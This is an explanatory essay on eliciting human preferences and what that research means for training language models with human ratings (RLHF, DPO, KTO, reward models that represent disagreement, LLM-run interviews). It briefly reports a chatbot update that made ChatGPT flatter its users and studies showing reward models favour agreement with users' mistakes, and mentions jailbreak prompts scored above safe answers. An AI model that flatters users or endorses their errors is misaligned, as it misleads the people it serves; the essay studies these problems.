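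Answers to the gamble depend partly on how the person feels about risk. Someone who dreads losing what they have will demand very good odds before risking death, so their answer makes the illness look milder than they find it. The time trade-off has its own distortions, which may push in both directions. Bleichrodt argued in 2002 that these partly cancel out, which would make the time trade-off less biased than the gamble.

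### Correcting the answers

If researchers know how a question distorts answers, they may be able to undo the distortion. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) proposed this in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*. Prospect theory, developed by Kahneman and Tversky, describes people as giving losses more weight than gains and as misjudging probabilities in a regular way. For a standard gamble with a stated chance p, the corrected value is

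value = w(p) / (w(p) + λ × v(1 − p))

Here w(p) and v(1 − p) are the weights people give to the chances of gaining and losing, and λ is how much more a loss counts than a gain. By standard estimates, λ is 2.25, and people treat a 90 per cent chance of a gain as if it were 71 per cent and a 10 per cent chance of a loss as if it were 17 per cent. An answer of 0.90 therefore becomes 0.71 / (0.71 + 2.25 × 0.17), or 0.65.

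In their experiment, the corrections removed the disagreement between two kinds of gambling question, one in which people adjusted a probability and one in which they adjusted a sure outcome. This is progress, because the uncorrected answers could not both be right. But the corrections use average estimates, which can be wrong for an individual. For a person who answered 0.90, the corrected value should be 0.81 if they counted losses and gains equally but misjudged probabilities in the usual way, and 0.90 if they had no distortions. Applying the average correction to a person with no distortions would create an error of 0.25. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker recommend their corrections for cases in which researchers can't go back to the respondents and sort out the inconsistencies with them.

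Moral choices between patients are harder to correct than choices between gambles. The correction for gambles relies on decades of measurements and on a standard, expected utility, that many people accept as the right way to handle risk. To correct for prominence, a researcher would need to know k, which Persson and colleagues did not measure. The researcher would also have to decide whether to correct the choices to fit the matching answers or the other way round. Someone who thinks that safety ought to take priority over cost will see the matching answers as the distorted ones.

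### Are there stable preferences to discover?

Charles Plott, whose experiments with Grether had failed to remove preference reversals, later argued that these reversals don't rule out stable preferences. Under his discovered preference hypothesis, published in 1996, people choose impulsively and inconsistently at first because the task is unfamiliar. With practice, incentives and feedback, they learn what they want and their choices become consistent. They may eventually also consider how other people will act. On this view, a survey of inexperienced people records their answers before they have learned what they want.

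Experiments in markets give the hypothesis some support. Cox and Grether (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, studied how incentives, repetition and feedback affected reversals inside and outside markets. Slovic credits them, along with Chu and Chu (1990), with eliminating reversals in settings that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Collins and James (2015) describe Cox and Grether's result more cautiously, as a reduction. Discussion can also reduce reversals. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of their 14 paid students about their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so once they understood how they could lose points in a cycle of trades. The other two insisted that their original answers reflected their true feelings.

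But consistency after training doesn't prove that the preference existed beforehand. A person who loses money whenever two answers conflict has a reason to make them agree, and can do so by changing either one. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) asked students whether they would buy various products at a price taken from the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked the most they would pay. Students with numbers above the median stated values 57 to 107 per cent higher than the rest, although everyone's values were sensibly ordered across related products. Ariely and his colleagues called this coherent arbitrariness. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2003) found that people in repeated auctions moved their bids towards the prices they had just seen, so market experience can also shape people's preferences.

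The experts in Persson and colleagues' study offer a rough test of whether experience helps in health care. Most had worked on setting priorities, and far fewer of them than of the public gave unusable answers to the matching question. They chose the safer treatment eight or nine percentage points less often than the public did, but still more than 80 per cent of the time. Experience may have helped a little, or the experts may have differed from the public in other ways to begin with.

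Plott's conditions are also hard to create for moral judgement. Someone who trades bets finds out within minutes what an inconsistency costs. A doctor who allocates kidneys eventually learns which patients survived. The doctor can use those outcomes to correct a mistaken belief about how much obesity affects a transplant, but can't learn from them how much a year on the waiting list ought to count.

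## What does this mean for language models trained on human ratings?

Comparing two chatbot answers is much the same task as comparing two kidney patients. But a kidney survey lists five features of each patient, while a chatbot's answer is text that nobody has broken down into features. Developers who use RLHF rely on a neural network to find whatever in the text predicts the raters' choices.

### From comparisons to a reward model

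Developers usually start with a language model that already follows instructions. It writes several answers to each of many prompts, and raters say which of two answers is better. The reward model is a network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score, r. Developers train it to minimise the average of

loss = −log σ(r(chosen answer) − r(rejected answer))

where σ is the logistic function. This is maximum likelihood under the Bradley–Terry model, with a network in place of the weighted sum. If the chosen answer leads by 0.5, the loss is 0.47, and if it trails by 0.5, the loss is 0.97.

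The network isn't bound by linearity, but it still gives each answer to a prompt one score, whatever the alternative and whoever is judging.

The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) describes proximal policy optimization (PPO) as having long been the default algorithm. A newer algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), simplifies PPO by comparing each answer with others to the same prompt.

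Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model but keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption. To score an answer, it divides the probability that the model being trained writes that answer by the probability that a fixed reference copy does, takes the logarithm, and multiplies by a constant. It then uses that score in the same Bradley–Terry loss.

AI laboratories publish only some details of how they train their models. DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on its R1 model describes automatic checks for maths and code alongside reward models fitted to preferences for general helpfulness and harmlessness. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that it combines several reward signals, which had included the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Ghafouri and colleagues, writing in 2026, accept that checkable rewards and synthetic data may make human ratings less central, but say preferences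 are still central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation. If so, developers rely on human raters most for questions that have no checkable answer, where the kidney studies found people's judgements hardest to model.

### Ratings without a preference behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should find out whether a rating expresses a preference before deciding how to combine it with others. A rating may express a settled view, a view formed on the spot, or no view at all. Political scientists call the last kind non-attitudes, following Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people's answers to the same political question, asked at different times, were only weakly related. People without a view may still answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

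The researchers applied these categories, plus one for faulty measurement, to the 44 cases in PRISM in which someone had given very different scores to identical exchanges.

| Kind of rating | Cases | Example of one person's scores | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No view | 25 | A routine greeting: 10, 50 and 100 | Leave out or give less weight |
| View formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
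| Faulty measurement | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Real but unsettled view | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be good: 63 and 85 | Use for training |

All 44 cases are inconsistent ratings, so the counts leave out settled views. The researchers also distinguished non-attitudes from constructed preferences mainly by content. If they saw no plausible basis for a preference, as with a greeting, they counted the rating as a non-attitude. This definition largely explains their finding that all the inconsistent ratings of generic content were non-attitudes.

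They propose four tests for a settled view. It should stay the same when the question is repeated at another time, reworded, or shown with its options in a different order, and it should fit the person's answers to related questions. None of these tests would reveal that raters understand the question differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, and each can be consistent. To detect such differences, researchers would have to interview raters or compare how groups respond to the same items.

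Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms for the wording test, a dataset in which 100 people scored prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. On three pairs of prompts that meant the same thing, 16.7 per cent of the ratings differed by more than 30 points between the two versions. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. The researchers also report that 36 per cent of all the ratings they compared in PluriHarms were inconsistent. This figure is too high because it counts any gap of 15 points or more, even though in four of the seven pairs one prompt was more harmful and a careful rater should have scored the two differently.

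The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters also scored prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. The scale may explain part of this gap, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to vary. Filtering out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts, though some close majorities would have flipped whichever raters the researchers removed.

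Developers could keep current practice and model the noise better, for example by giving each rater their own error rate or each prompt its own difficulty. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models are available and could in principle fit the inconsistencies, but they object that different kinds of answer need different remedies. A developer should discard an answer that carries no information about values, but rewrite the question if an answer holds only under one wording. This objection is sound, because a developer can't tell from an error rate which remedy to use. Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that errors leaning towards leniency don't average out. This argument is weaker, since a model with a separate leniency term for each rater could represent the pattern.

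Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting ratings in this way produces better reward models. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute share their broader worry. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, they list biased and context-sensitive judgement among five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI and call for research on how people make these judgements.

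### Disagreements the reward model can't see

Even raters with settled views cause problems if the reward model's input omits something that affects their ratings. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this missing information hidden context. It may be who the rater is, which instructions they followed, or a passing lapse of attention. By this definition, the decision rule a rater used is hidden context too.

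Suppose 55 per cent of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 45 per cent rank them B, C, A. Each row shows how often raters would choose that answer over the others.

| | Over A | Over B | Over C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

B has the highest average, although a majority prefers A to B. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss ranks answers by this average, which amounts to the Borda count from voting theory. In this example, the best-fitting scores predict that 37 per cent of raters would choose A over B, but 55 per cent do. A language model trained to maximise the score would give answer B.

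Ranking B first is defensible because no rater ranks it last. The team behind the food-donation system chose the Borda rule, but RLHF developers use it without deciding to. Under this rule, the result also depends on answers that no rater ranks first. C is one of these, and if it were missing from the data, A would win.

The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give any answer any score. Real reward models meet none of these conditions exactly, and the choice of pairs can reverse the result. If raters in the example compared A with B more than four and a half times as often as each of the other pairs, A would come first.

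A rater who understands the rule can exploit it. If everyone in the 55 per cent group falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 45 per cent and A would win. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) reviews research showing that raters sometimes depart from their own judgement when they think an AI system will learn from them, though their motive is to teach the system desirable norms.

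Comparisons also don't record how much each person stands to gain or lose. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. If 80 per cent of users lose one unit of value from reading about it and 20 per cent gain ten (in invented units), users gain 1.2 units on average. But four out of five comparisons go against mentioning the grant, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. No method that uses only comparisons can always recover the average, because people choose the same option whether their preference for it is mild or strong.

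Some hidden context is harmless. If it adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, as momentary slips might, ranking answers by how often they win comparisons generally gives the same order as ranking them by average value. The standard noise assumption is therefore safest when raters want the same thing and make unrelated mistakes.

### What raters respond to

Raters who read quickly may judge an answer by something easier to notice than its quality, such as its length (the best-known example) or how confident it sounds. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found that a reward based only on length reproduced most of RLHF's improvement in the settings they studied. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied how assertive answers sounded and found that this skewed how many factual errors people noticed.

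Raters also favour answers that agree with the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed human comparisons and found that raters were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's stated views. People sometimes preferred a well-written answer that endorsed a user's mistake to a correct one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. The company said that a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery.

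These shortcuts resemble the one-reason decisions in the kidney interviews, but choices alone can't show that a rater used a shortcut. Long answers often contain more information, so a rater who checks every claim may also prefer them. The experiment on assertiveness is better evidence because the researchers changed the tone themselves.

Shortcuts also vary with the material. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found no clear difference in length between the answers its raters preferred and those they rejected. The study capped answers at 128 tokens (words or parts of words), which left little room for them to differ in length.

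The study mainly tested whether people give the same verdict when they score answers separately, from 1 to 7, as when they compare them. In 500 human comparisons, the two methods gave different verdicts 59 per cent of the time. In most of these cases, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. The methods produced opposite winners in 14 per cent of all comparisons, or about a third of those where both produced a winner.

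Some of this is disagreement between people. On the comparison task, one rater's verdict matched the majority of three others only 63 per cent of the time, counting half a match when only one side called a tie. The format probably mattered as well. In one example, people comparing two answers liked the denser one and found the other dull, while people scoring them separately marked the dense answer down for not following the instructions. The people scoring separately were in the same position as Lichtenstein and Slovic's student when he priced a bet with no other bet beside it.

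The feedback format also affected which model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, both supplied by GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers from a small language model. Human judges then judged the picks against a reference model's answers. When they compared answers directly, the comparison-trained model's picks won 45.1 per cent of the time and the score-trained model's picks won 39.2 per cent. When they scored answers separately, that lead disappeared. The problem isn't specific to these long-obsolete language models. A developer who uses the same format to collect preferences and test models can mistake a match between formats for better quality.

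### Judging the outcome or the decision

When raters judge a sequence of actions instead of a single answer, a developer also has to assume what they are judging. Developers usually assume that people prefer the sequence with the larger total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people instead judge how far each sequence departs from the best available course of action, which the paper calls regret.

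In their simplest example, a vehicle loses one point for every step it takes towards a goal. One clip shows it moving two steps closer, and another shows it moving two steps away. Both total −2, so a model based on total reward predicts an even split. The regret is

regret = best total possible from the start − (points earned + best total possible from the end)

If the vehicle starts five steps away, moving closer has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and moving away has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Almost anyone who knew the goal would prefer the first clip, as the regret model predicts.

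To test this, Knox and colleagues taught people to drive a delivery van around a grid, where streets cost money, coins earned some, and hitting a sheep cost $50. They then asked 50 people to choose between short clips, and collected 1,812 preferences. Guessing gave people's actual answers a typical probability of about 50 per cent (an average loss of 0.69), compared with 54 per cent for the total reward model (0.62) and 57 per cent for the regret model (0.57). Regret described people's preferences better than total reward did, but most of the uncertainty remained.

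Confusing total reward with regret can reverse what a system learns. If clips are equally long, adding the same amount to the reward for every step doesn't change which clip has the larger total. Choices based on totals are therefore the same whether each step loses a point or earns one, even though a van should hurry to its destination in the first case and avoid arriving in the second. Regret doesn't have this flaw, because it is measured against the best course of action, which differs between the two cases.

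For ordinary chatbot training the distinction largely disappears, because raters usually judge one answer at a time. In the same group's follow-up paper, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that the main method for fine-tuning language models can be derived from either assumption. They expect the distinction to matter when people judge longer tasks. A rater who watches an AI agent gamble and win might approve of the profit or disapprove of the gamble, and the recorded preference won't show which they were judging.

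### Training objectives based on prospect theory

One proposed remedy is to build human biases into the training objective. In *KTO* (2024), Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced Kahneman–Tversky optimization, which only needs each answer to be labeled good or bad. It scores answers the same way as DPO but compares each score with a reference point instead of a rival answer's score. An S-shaped curve then converts the difference into a value, so that further gains or losses matter less and less. Developers can also weight good and bad answers differently.

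Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO matched or outperformed methods that use pairs. Its good-or-bad labels are also easier to collect, and *MR-Align* (2025), which uses KTO to make reasoning models more factual, notes that it works well with unequal numbers of good and bad examples. These practical advantages don't show that the curve describes a rater. Prospect theory describes how people value outcomes such as winning $100, but the outcome in KTO is a change in the probability that a model writes a given answer, which no rater sees.

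Liu and colleagues added the theory's account of misjudged probabilities, in which people overweight extreme outcomes. In their illustration, someone treats a 20 per cent chance of the top prize as 30 per cent and a 60 per cent chance of a middling prize as 50 per cent. They propose that people similarly misjudge what a language model is likely to write. PPO and GRPO use clipping to limit how much an update can gain from changing the probability of any one token. Liu and colleagues prove that this clipping is a limiting case of sampling answers by such distorted probabilities.

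The "humanline" versions of DPO, KTO and GRPO clip these changes earlier in the calculation and regularly update the reference copy of the model. With these two modifications, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a fixed set of answers matched one trained on fresh answers from the model itself. Without them, the model trained on fresh answers beat a common opponent 1.3 to 1.6 times as often as the model trained on the fixed set. For GRPO, training on the fixed set was also more than six times faster.

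This is useful engineering but weak evidence about people. A reward model scored the training answers and GPT-4.1 judged the results, so no person did either. Liu and colleagues acknowledge assuming that the distortion has the same shape for text as for money. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference copy. GRPO also benefited on maths problems, where a program checks the answer and human perception should be irrelevant. Liu and colleagues suggest that perception may still matter because the reasoning is in human language, but a simpler explanation is that the changes stabilise training. Neither the KTO paper nor the humanline paper tested whether its method reflects how people actually judge.

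Even if prospect theory described people's judgments correctly, a developer would have to decide whether a model should reproduce the distortions it describes. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker used the theory to remove such distortions from people's answers, whereas KTO and humanline build them into training.

### Reward models that represent disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose giving each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. In one version, the reward model outputs a mean μ and a spread s for each answer, and the chance of choosing A over B is

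P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide spread indicates that something hidden affects how raters judge the answer. More data won't remove it, because it represents disagreement and not a shortage of evidence.

The researchers tested this on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which some raters were instructed to choose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The reward model's input did not include which instruction applied. The visible text explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the researchers mixed the two, so the method did detect that something was missing.

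They also used the spread to guard against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25 per cent of jailbreak prompts. Another version of their model, which spreads probability over a set of possible scores, initially did so for 32 per cent. When they ranked answers by a score near the bottom of each range, the figure fell to 13 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness questions was 66 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for the standard model.

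These results concern reward models, not chatbots trained with them. Caution was also the right policy here because one group of raters was looking for harm. In the Pell Grant example, ranking answers by their worst plausible score might suppress the information even more, since most users dislike it. A wide spread of scores shows a developer where to investigate, but not what to do or whether raters hold different values, read the instructions differently or used different shortcuts. Siththaranjan and colleagues also did not test whether the model followed anyone's reasoning.

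### Training the raters

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people fit the model, reversing the usual approach. They used the delivery game, where they knew the true rewards because they had taught them to participants. In one experiment, they displayed each clip's total reward or its regret. In another, they taught people to calculate one of the two and practise using it. In a third, they changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to one about immediate outcomes or good decision-making.

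| Method | People per group | Did choices move towards total reward? | Did they move towards regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the figure | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach the calculation | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it, then switch to a new game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Change the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | No clear effect |

Developers can't show raters the figure in practice, because a developer who already knew the true reward wouldn't need raters. The practical methods had mixed results. Training people to use total reward changed their choices but led to a worse learned reward function in the original game, apparently because totals leave too much undetermined. In a version of the game with random teleportation, a question meant to focus people on expected outcomes instead moved them significantly towards judging by regret.

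Rater training is the only one of these remedies that tries to change how people reach their answers. A model fitted to trained raters could be cognitively faithful simply because the raters had learned its steps. However, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues measured how well each model predicted choices, and did not trace what people looked at or calculated. Their closest evidence about how people chose is that, after the switch to a new game, people trained on regret reported more difficulty concentrating and following the method than people trained on total reward.

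They stress that they want to change how people express their preferences, not what people value. This distinction is clear in the game because participants had learned the dollar value of every coin and sheep. A rater judging whether a chatbot should take sides on a political question hasn't been told what each answer is worth. If the rater forms a view while answering, training them to consider only certain things may also change that view.

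## Would it help to ask people to explain their judgements?

People can sometimes tell a researcher in one sentence what would otherwise take many choices to find out. Suppose a respondent ignores waiting time until it reaches a certain number of years, from one to ten. Even if the researcher knew there was a cut-off and the respondent always answered consistently, finding it could take four well-chosen comparisons, because each answer at best halves the range. Every other feature might have its own cut-off to find.

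People who make the same choices can also have different reasons for them. The people Keswani and colleagues interviewed about kidneys had different reasons for favouring patients who had waited longer. Some took a long wait as a sign of urgent need, some were thinking of the years spent on dialysis, and some thought it fair to serve people in order of arrival. A fitted model could give all of them the same weight for waiting time. But a patient can join the list before starting dialysis, and then only the last reason clearly applies. Similarly, some interviewees counted heavy drinking against a patient because it suggested that the patient wouldn't look after the new kidney, and others because they held the patient responsible for it. These two groups might disagree about a patient who gave up drinking years ago.

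All of this depends on people knowing their reasons and reporting them correctly. Psychologists have argued for half a century about how well people can do this.

### Reasons that people get wrong

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by to judge the quality of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. People preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked directly whether it could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

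People can also credit the wrong influence. In a 1931 experiment that Nisbett and Wilson discuss, Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach both at once. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving. Most then found the answer within 45 seconds, but fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. Some had earlier seen him twirl a weight on a cord, which he had found did not help. Everyone in this group credited the twirling and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

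Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain themselves much as an outsider would, by working out what could plausibly have influenced them. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by varying five facts in a job applicant's file, such as whether she had spilled coffee at her interview. Women read the file, rated the applicant on four qualities, and reported how each fact had affected each rating. Other people, who hadn't seen the file, guessed what the effects would be.

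For ratings of intelligence, the readers' reports correlated at 0.94 with the true effects, and the outsiders' guesses correlated at 0.98. Since the outsiders did just as well, the readers' accuracy didn't show that they had observed their own thinking. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the outsiders made much the same mistakes.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Each correlation compares group averages for only five facts, so a correlation of 0.11 is compatible with almost any true value. Averages also can't show whether a particular reader knew her own reasons. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

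*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have misunderstood what the shoppers were introspecting about. A shopper could be right that she chose a pair because it seemed softer, without knowing that its position had made it seem softer. If so, asking for reasons may still reveal which features a respondent considered, but it is a poor way to detect influences such as the order of the options. Researchers can measure the effect of order by shuffling the options.

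### Defending a choice they never made

People can fluently explain a choice they didn't make. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenters handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. On three of the 15, they used sleight of hand to give the person the rejected photograph instead.

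Participants detected no more than about a quarter of the swaps, even counting suspicions they mentioned only afterwards. The researchers called this choice blindness. Some participants justified their supposed choice by a detail that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. The researchers found no clear difference between explanations of real and swapped choices in how emotional, specific or certain they were. A researcher therefore can't identify the genuine explanations by how convincing they sound.

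Moral opinions are vulnerable too. For *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg asked 160 people how far they agreed with 12 statements about moral principles or current issues. The researchers then used a trick with the paper form to reverse the meaning of two statements, so that someone who had agreed that an act was permissible now appeared to have agreed that it wasn't. When they asked participants to discuss their answers, 69 per cent missed at least one reversal, and many argued clearly for the opposite of what they had marked a few minutes earlier.

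These experiments show that people can give reasons they didn't act on, so an explanation by itself is weak evidence of how someone reached a judgement. The experiments don't show that people also invent their reasons when nobody has tampered with their answers.

Explaining a judgement can also change it. In a study of political attitudes, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) showed 140 people some of their own answers altered to the opposite position. Those who accepted an altered answer tended to move towards it, and the shift was still there a week later. It was considerably larger among people the researchers had asked for supporting arguments. Asking someone to justify a hasty or mistaken answer may therefore make them believe it.

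This matters for RLHF because some developers collect explanations along with preferences. Nvidia's HelpSteer2-Preference dataset, for example, includes written justifications from its raters. A developer could check such justifications by occasionally presenting the rejected answer as the rater's choice and asking why they preferred it. Raters might notice more swaps than people looking at faces, because they can reread both answers, or fewer, because long answers on the same subject are easy to confuse. If they often defended the answer they had rejected, training a reward model on their reasons could add errors to those already in their choices.

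### Comparing reported and fitted weights

Another way to test self-knowledge is to ask people how much weight they gave each feature and compare their answers with weights fitted to their choices. Hoffman did this with two judges and found a close match for one and a poor match for the other. In 1971, Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed a number of such studies, mostly of clinical psychologists and stockbrokers, and concluded that every study that allowed the comparison had found serious discrepancies.

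Nisbett and Wilson pointed out that nearly all the studies had also found some agreement. They suspected that the experts were reciting what they had learned in training. To test this, they suggested also asking a stockbroker to guess a colleague's weights. If that guess predicted the stockbroker's own choices as well as the stockbroker's self-report did, the self-report would not be evidence of self-knowledge.

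The fitted weights may also be at fault, because the older studies generally assumed that everyone used a weighted sum. *Some Conditions Affecting the Utility of Subjectively Weighted Models in Decision Making* (1979) found that fitted weights reproduced people's judgements better than the weights they reported. But when people described an essentially linear policy, the two sets of weights gave closely matching predictions. Someone who describes a threshold may therefore seem to lack self-knowledge only because the researcher's formula can't represent one.

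*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) covers several ways people might choose. In three studies with 300 recruits each, people made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that differed on nine attributes. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute and whether they had used any of three common heuristics. The researchers fitted a weighted sum of the attributes and six alternatives built from the heuristics to each person's choices. Only 40 per cent of people appeared to have used the weighted sum.

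Reported and fitted weights agreed well, with average correlations of 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. About half the people in the studies of homes seemed to have used a single attribute, and they only had to name it to get a correlation of 1. Without the single-attribute users in each study, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

To find out whether people were merely inferring their weights from their own choices, Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for guessing the weights accurately. The people themselves were more accurate than the observers, so they apparently knew something that the choices didn't reveal. This is the best evidence in favour of asking people, and it answers Nisbett and Wilson with the same kind of comparison they had used.

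People were less accurate about their procedure than about their weights. Those who had used a heuristic, according to the fitted models, were only about twice as likely to report it as those who hadn't. But the researchers fitted those models to choices alone, so when a person's report contradicts the model, the report may be right. Still, a cognitively faithful model needs the procedure as well as the weights, and the support for self-report is weaker for the procedure.

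Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, worry that long series of choices tire people and push them towards simple rules they wouldn't normally use. Their method needs only 14 choices, each among three homes with six attributes. Afterwards, people divide 100 per cent among the attributes according to how much each counted in their choices, not how much they now think it should count. In one of their studies, people who knew better how much weight they gave each attribute were also more satisfied with their choices.

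### Thinking aloud or explaining afterwards

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied to Nisbett and Wilson that researchers get inaccurate reports when they ask about something people never paid attention to, because people then have to infer an answer. When people think aloud during a task, they only have to voice what is already on their mind, which Ericsson and Simon argue doesn't alter their thinking. But asking for reasons makes people look for information they might not otherwise have considered, and this can change how they do the task.

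The kind of report matters as well as the timing. A respondent who is asked "Did you use a cut-off for waiting time?" can say yes without remembering anything. If the same person mutters "five years and seven, that's close enough" while reading about patients A and B, the remark is hard to explain unless they were comparing the waits. Ericsson and Simon also warn that repeated tasks become automatic, leaving fewer steps for people to report, so it would be better to record someone's thoughts on their first few kidney comparisons than on their sixtieth.

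After the last choice in the kidney interviews, Keswani and colleagues showed people five descriptions of how they might have decided, including going with their gut and minimising regret. Most rated if-then rules and weighing features highest, though they could say only which features counted for more. Many also confused the method they had used with the one they would recommend as a policy.

The reasons people gave while deciding were more informative than these later descriptions, as Ericsson and Simon would predict. However, the interviewers had encouraged people to give reasons, so this wasn't pure thinking aloud, and some people changed their minds as they explained. People may also have described their judgements as a weighted sum because it sounds careful. Someone who had looked only at life-years could agree that they had "weighed" the features.

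### Written instructions against choices

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested whether people convey their preferences to an AI agent better in words or through choices. They analysed data from 267 US adults. Participants chose between the lotteries in each of 13 pairs, then wrote a prompt telling an agent how to choose for them. They could look back at their choices while writing, and had to spend at least a minute on the page. Their bonus could depend on the agent's decisions, so they had a reason to write a useful prompt.

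People then judged 13 new pairs without knowing that the researchers would compare their answers with the agents' predictions. Each agent was a copy of Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, given different information about the person.

| Information given to the agent | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's prompt | 71% |
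| A prompt written by AI from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The three-point advantage of choices over prompts is statistically clear but small, at less than half a question per person. Only two choices were needed to match the prompt, as long as they came from the hard pairs or from a set designed to expose departures from standard economic theory. Two easy choices fell short because nearly everyone answers easy questions the same way.

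Because AI-written prompts did about as well as the choices themselves, Ellis and Huang conclude that people struggle to put their preferences into words. That is plausible, but the AI prompts averaged 1,546 characters and the human ones 239, so some people may have written too little. The AI also worked from people's choices, so although its success shows that text can carry the information in those choices, people may not have been able to write such a text by introspection. When the researchers repeated the exercise with GPT-5.4, its prompts predicted only 71 per cent of choices.

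Written prompts did worst for people whose choices departed from expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice. For example, someone might take a sure prize over an 80 per cent chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of the larger prize to a 25 per cent chance of the smaller. Under the theory, the preference should not change, because the second pair is the first with both chances divided by four. Researchers could observe up to four such patterns per person. Each additional one went with a drop of 4.1 percentage points in the accuracy of predictions based on the prompt, compared with 2.6 points for predictions based on the choices.

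People couldn't reliably tell which method suited them. When they had to pick one of the two agents to act for them, 56 per cent of those for whom the choice made a difference picked the more accurate one, which is not significantly better than chance (p = 0.133). Most picked the agent they expected to do better, but their expectations were often wrong.

The experiment measured only how accurately people's choices could be predicted, so it doesn't show how they made them. A standard economic model fitted to the same 13 choices predicted 75 per cent of the new ones, statistically no different from the agent's 74 per cent, but the two made the same prediction only 80 per cent of the time. A short prompt could also describe someone's reasoning correctly and still predict poorly because it left out the unusual cases.

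A developer could give an agent both kinds of information, but would have to decide which to trust when they conflict. When the choices and the prompt pointed to different predictions, Claude followed the prompt 67 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 49 per cent. If the developer doesn't decide, the result will depend on which language model they use.

### Interviews run by language models

Many people leave things out of a written prompt because they don't know what the reader needs, but an interviewer can ask about what is missing. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 asked people questions or showed them borderline cases about, for example, which articles they would like to read and when it is acceptable to steal bread. It then used their responses to predict their answers to new cases. These conversations were often more informative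 than prompts people wrote or examples they labelled, and people found that they took less effort.

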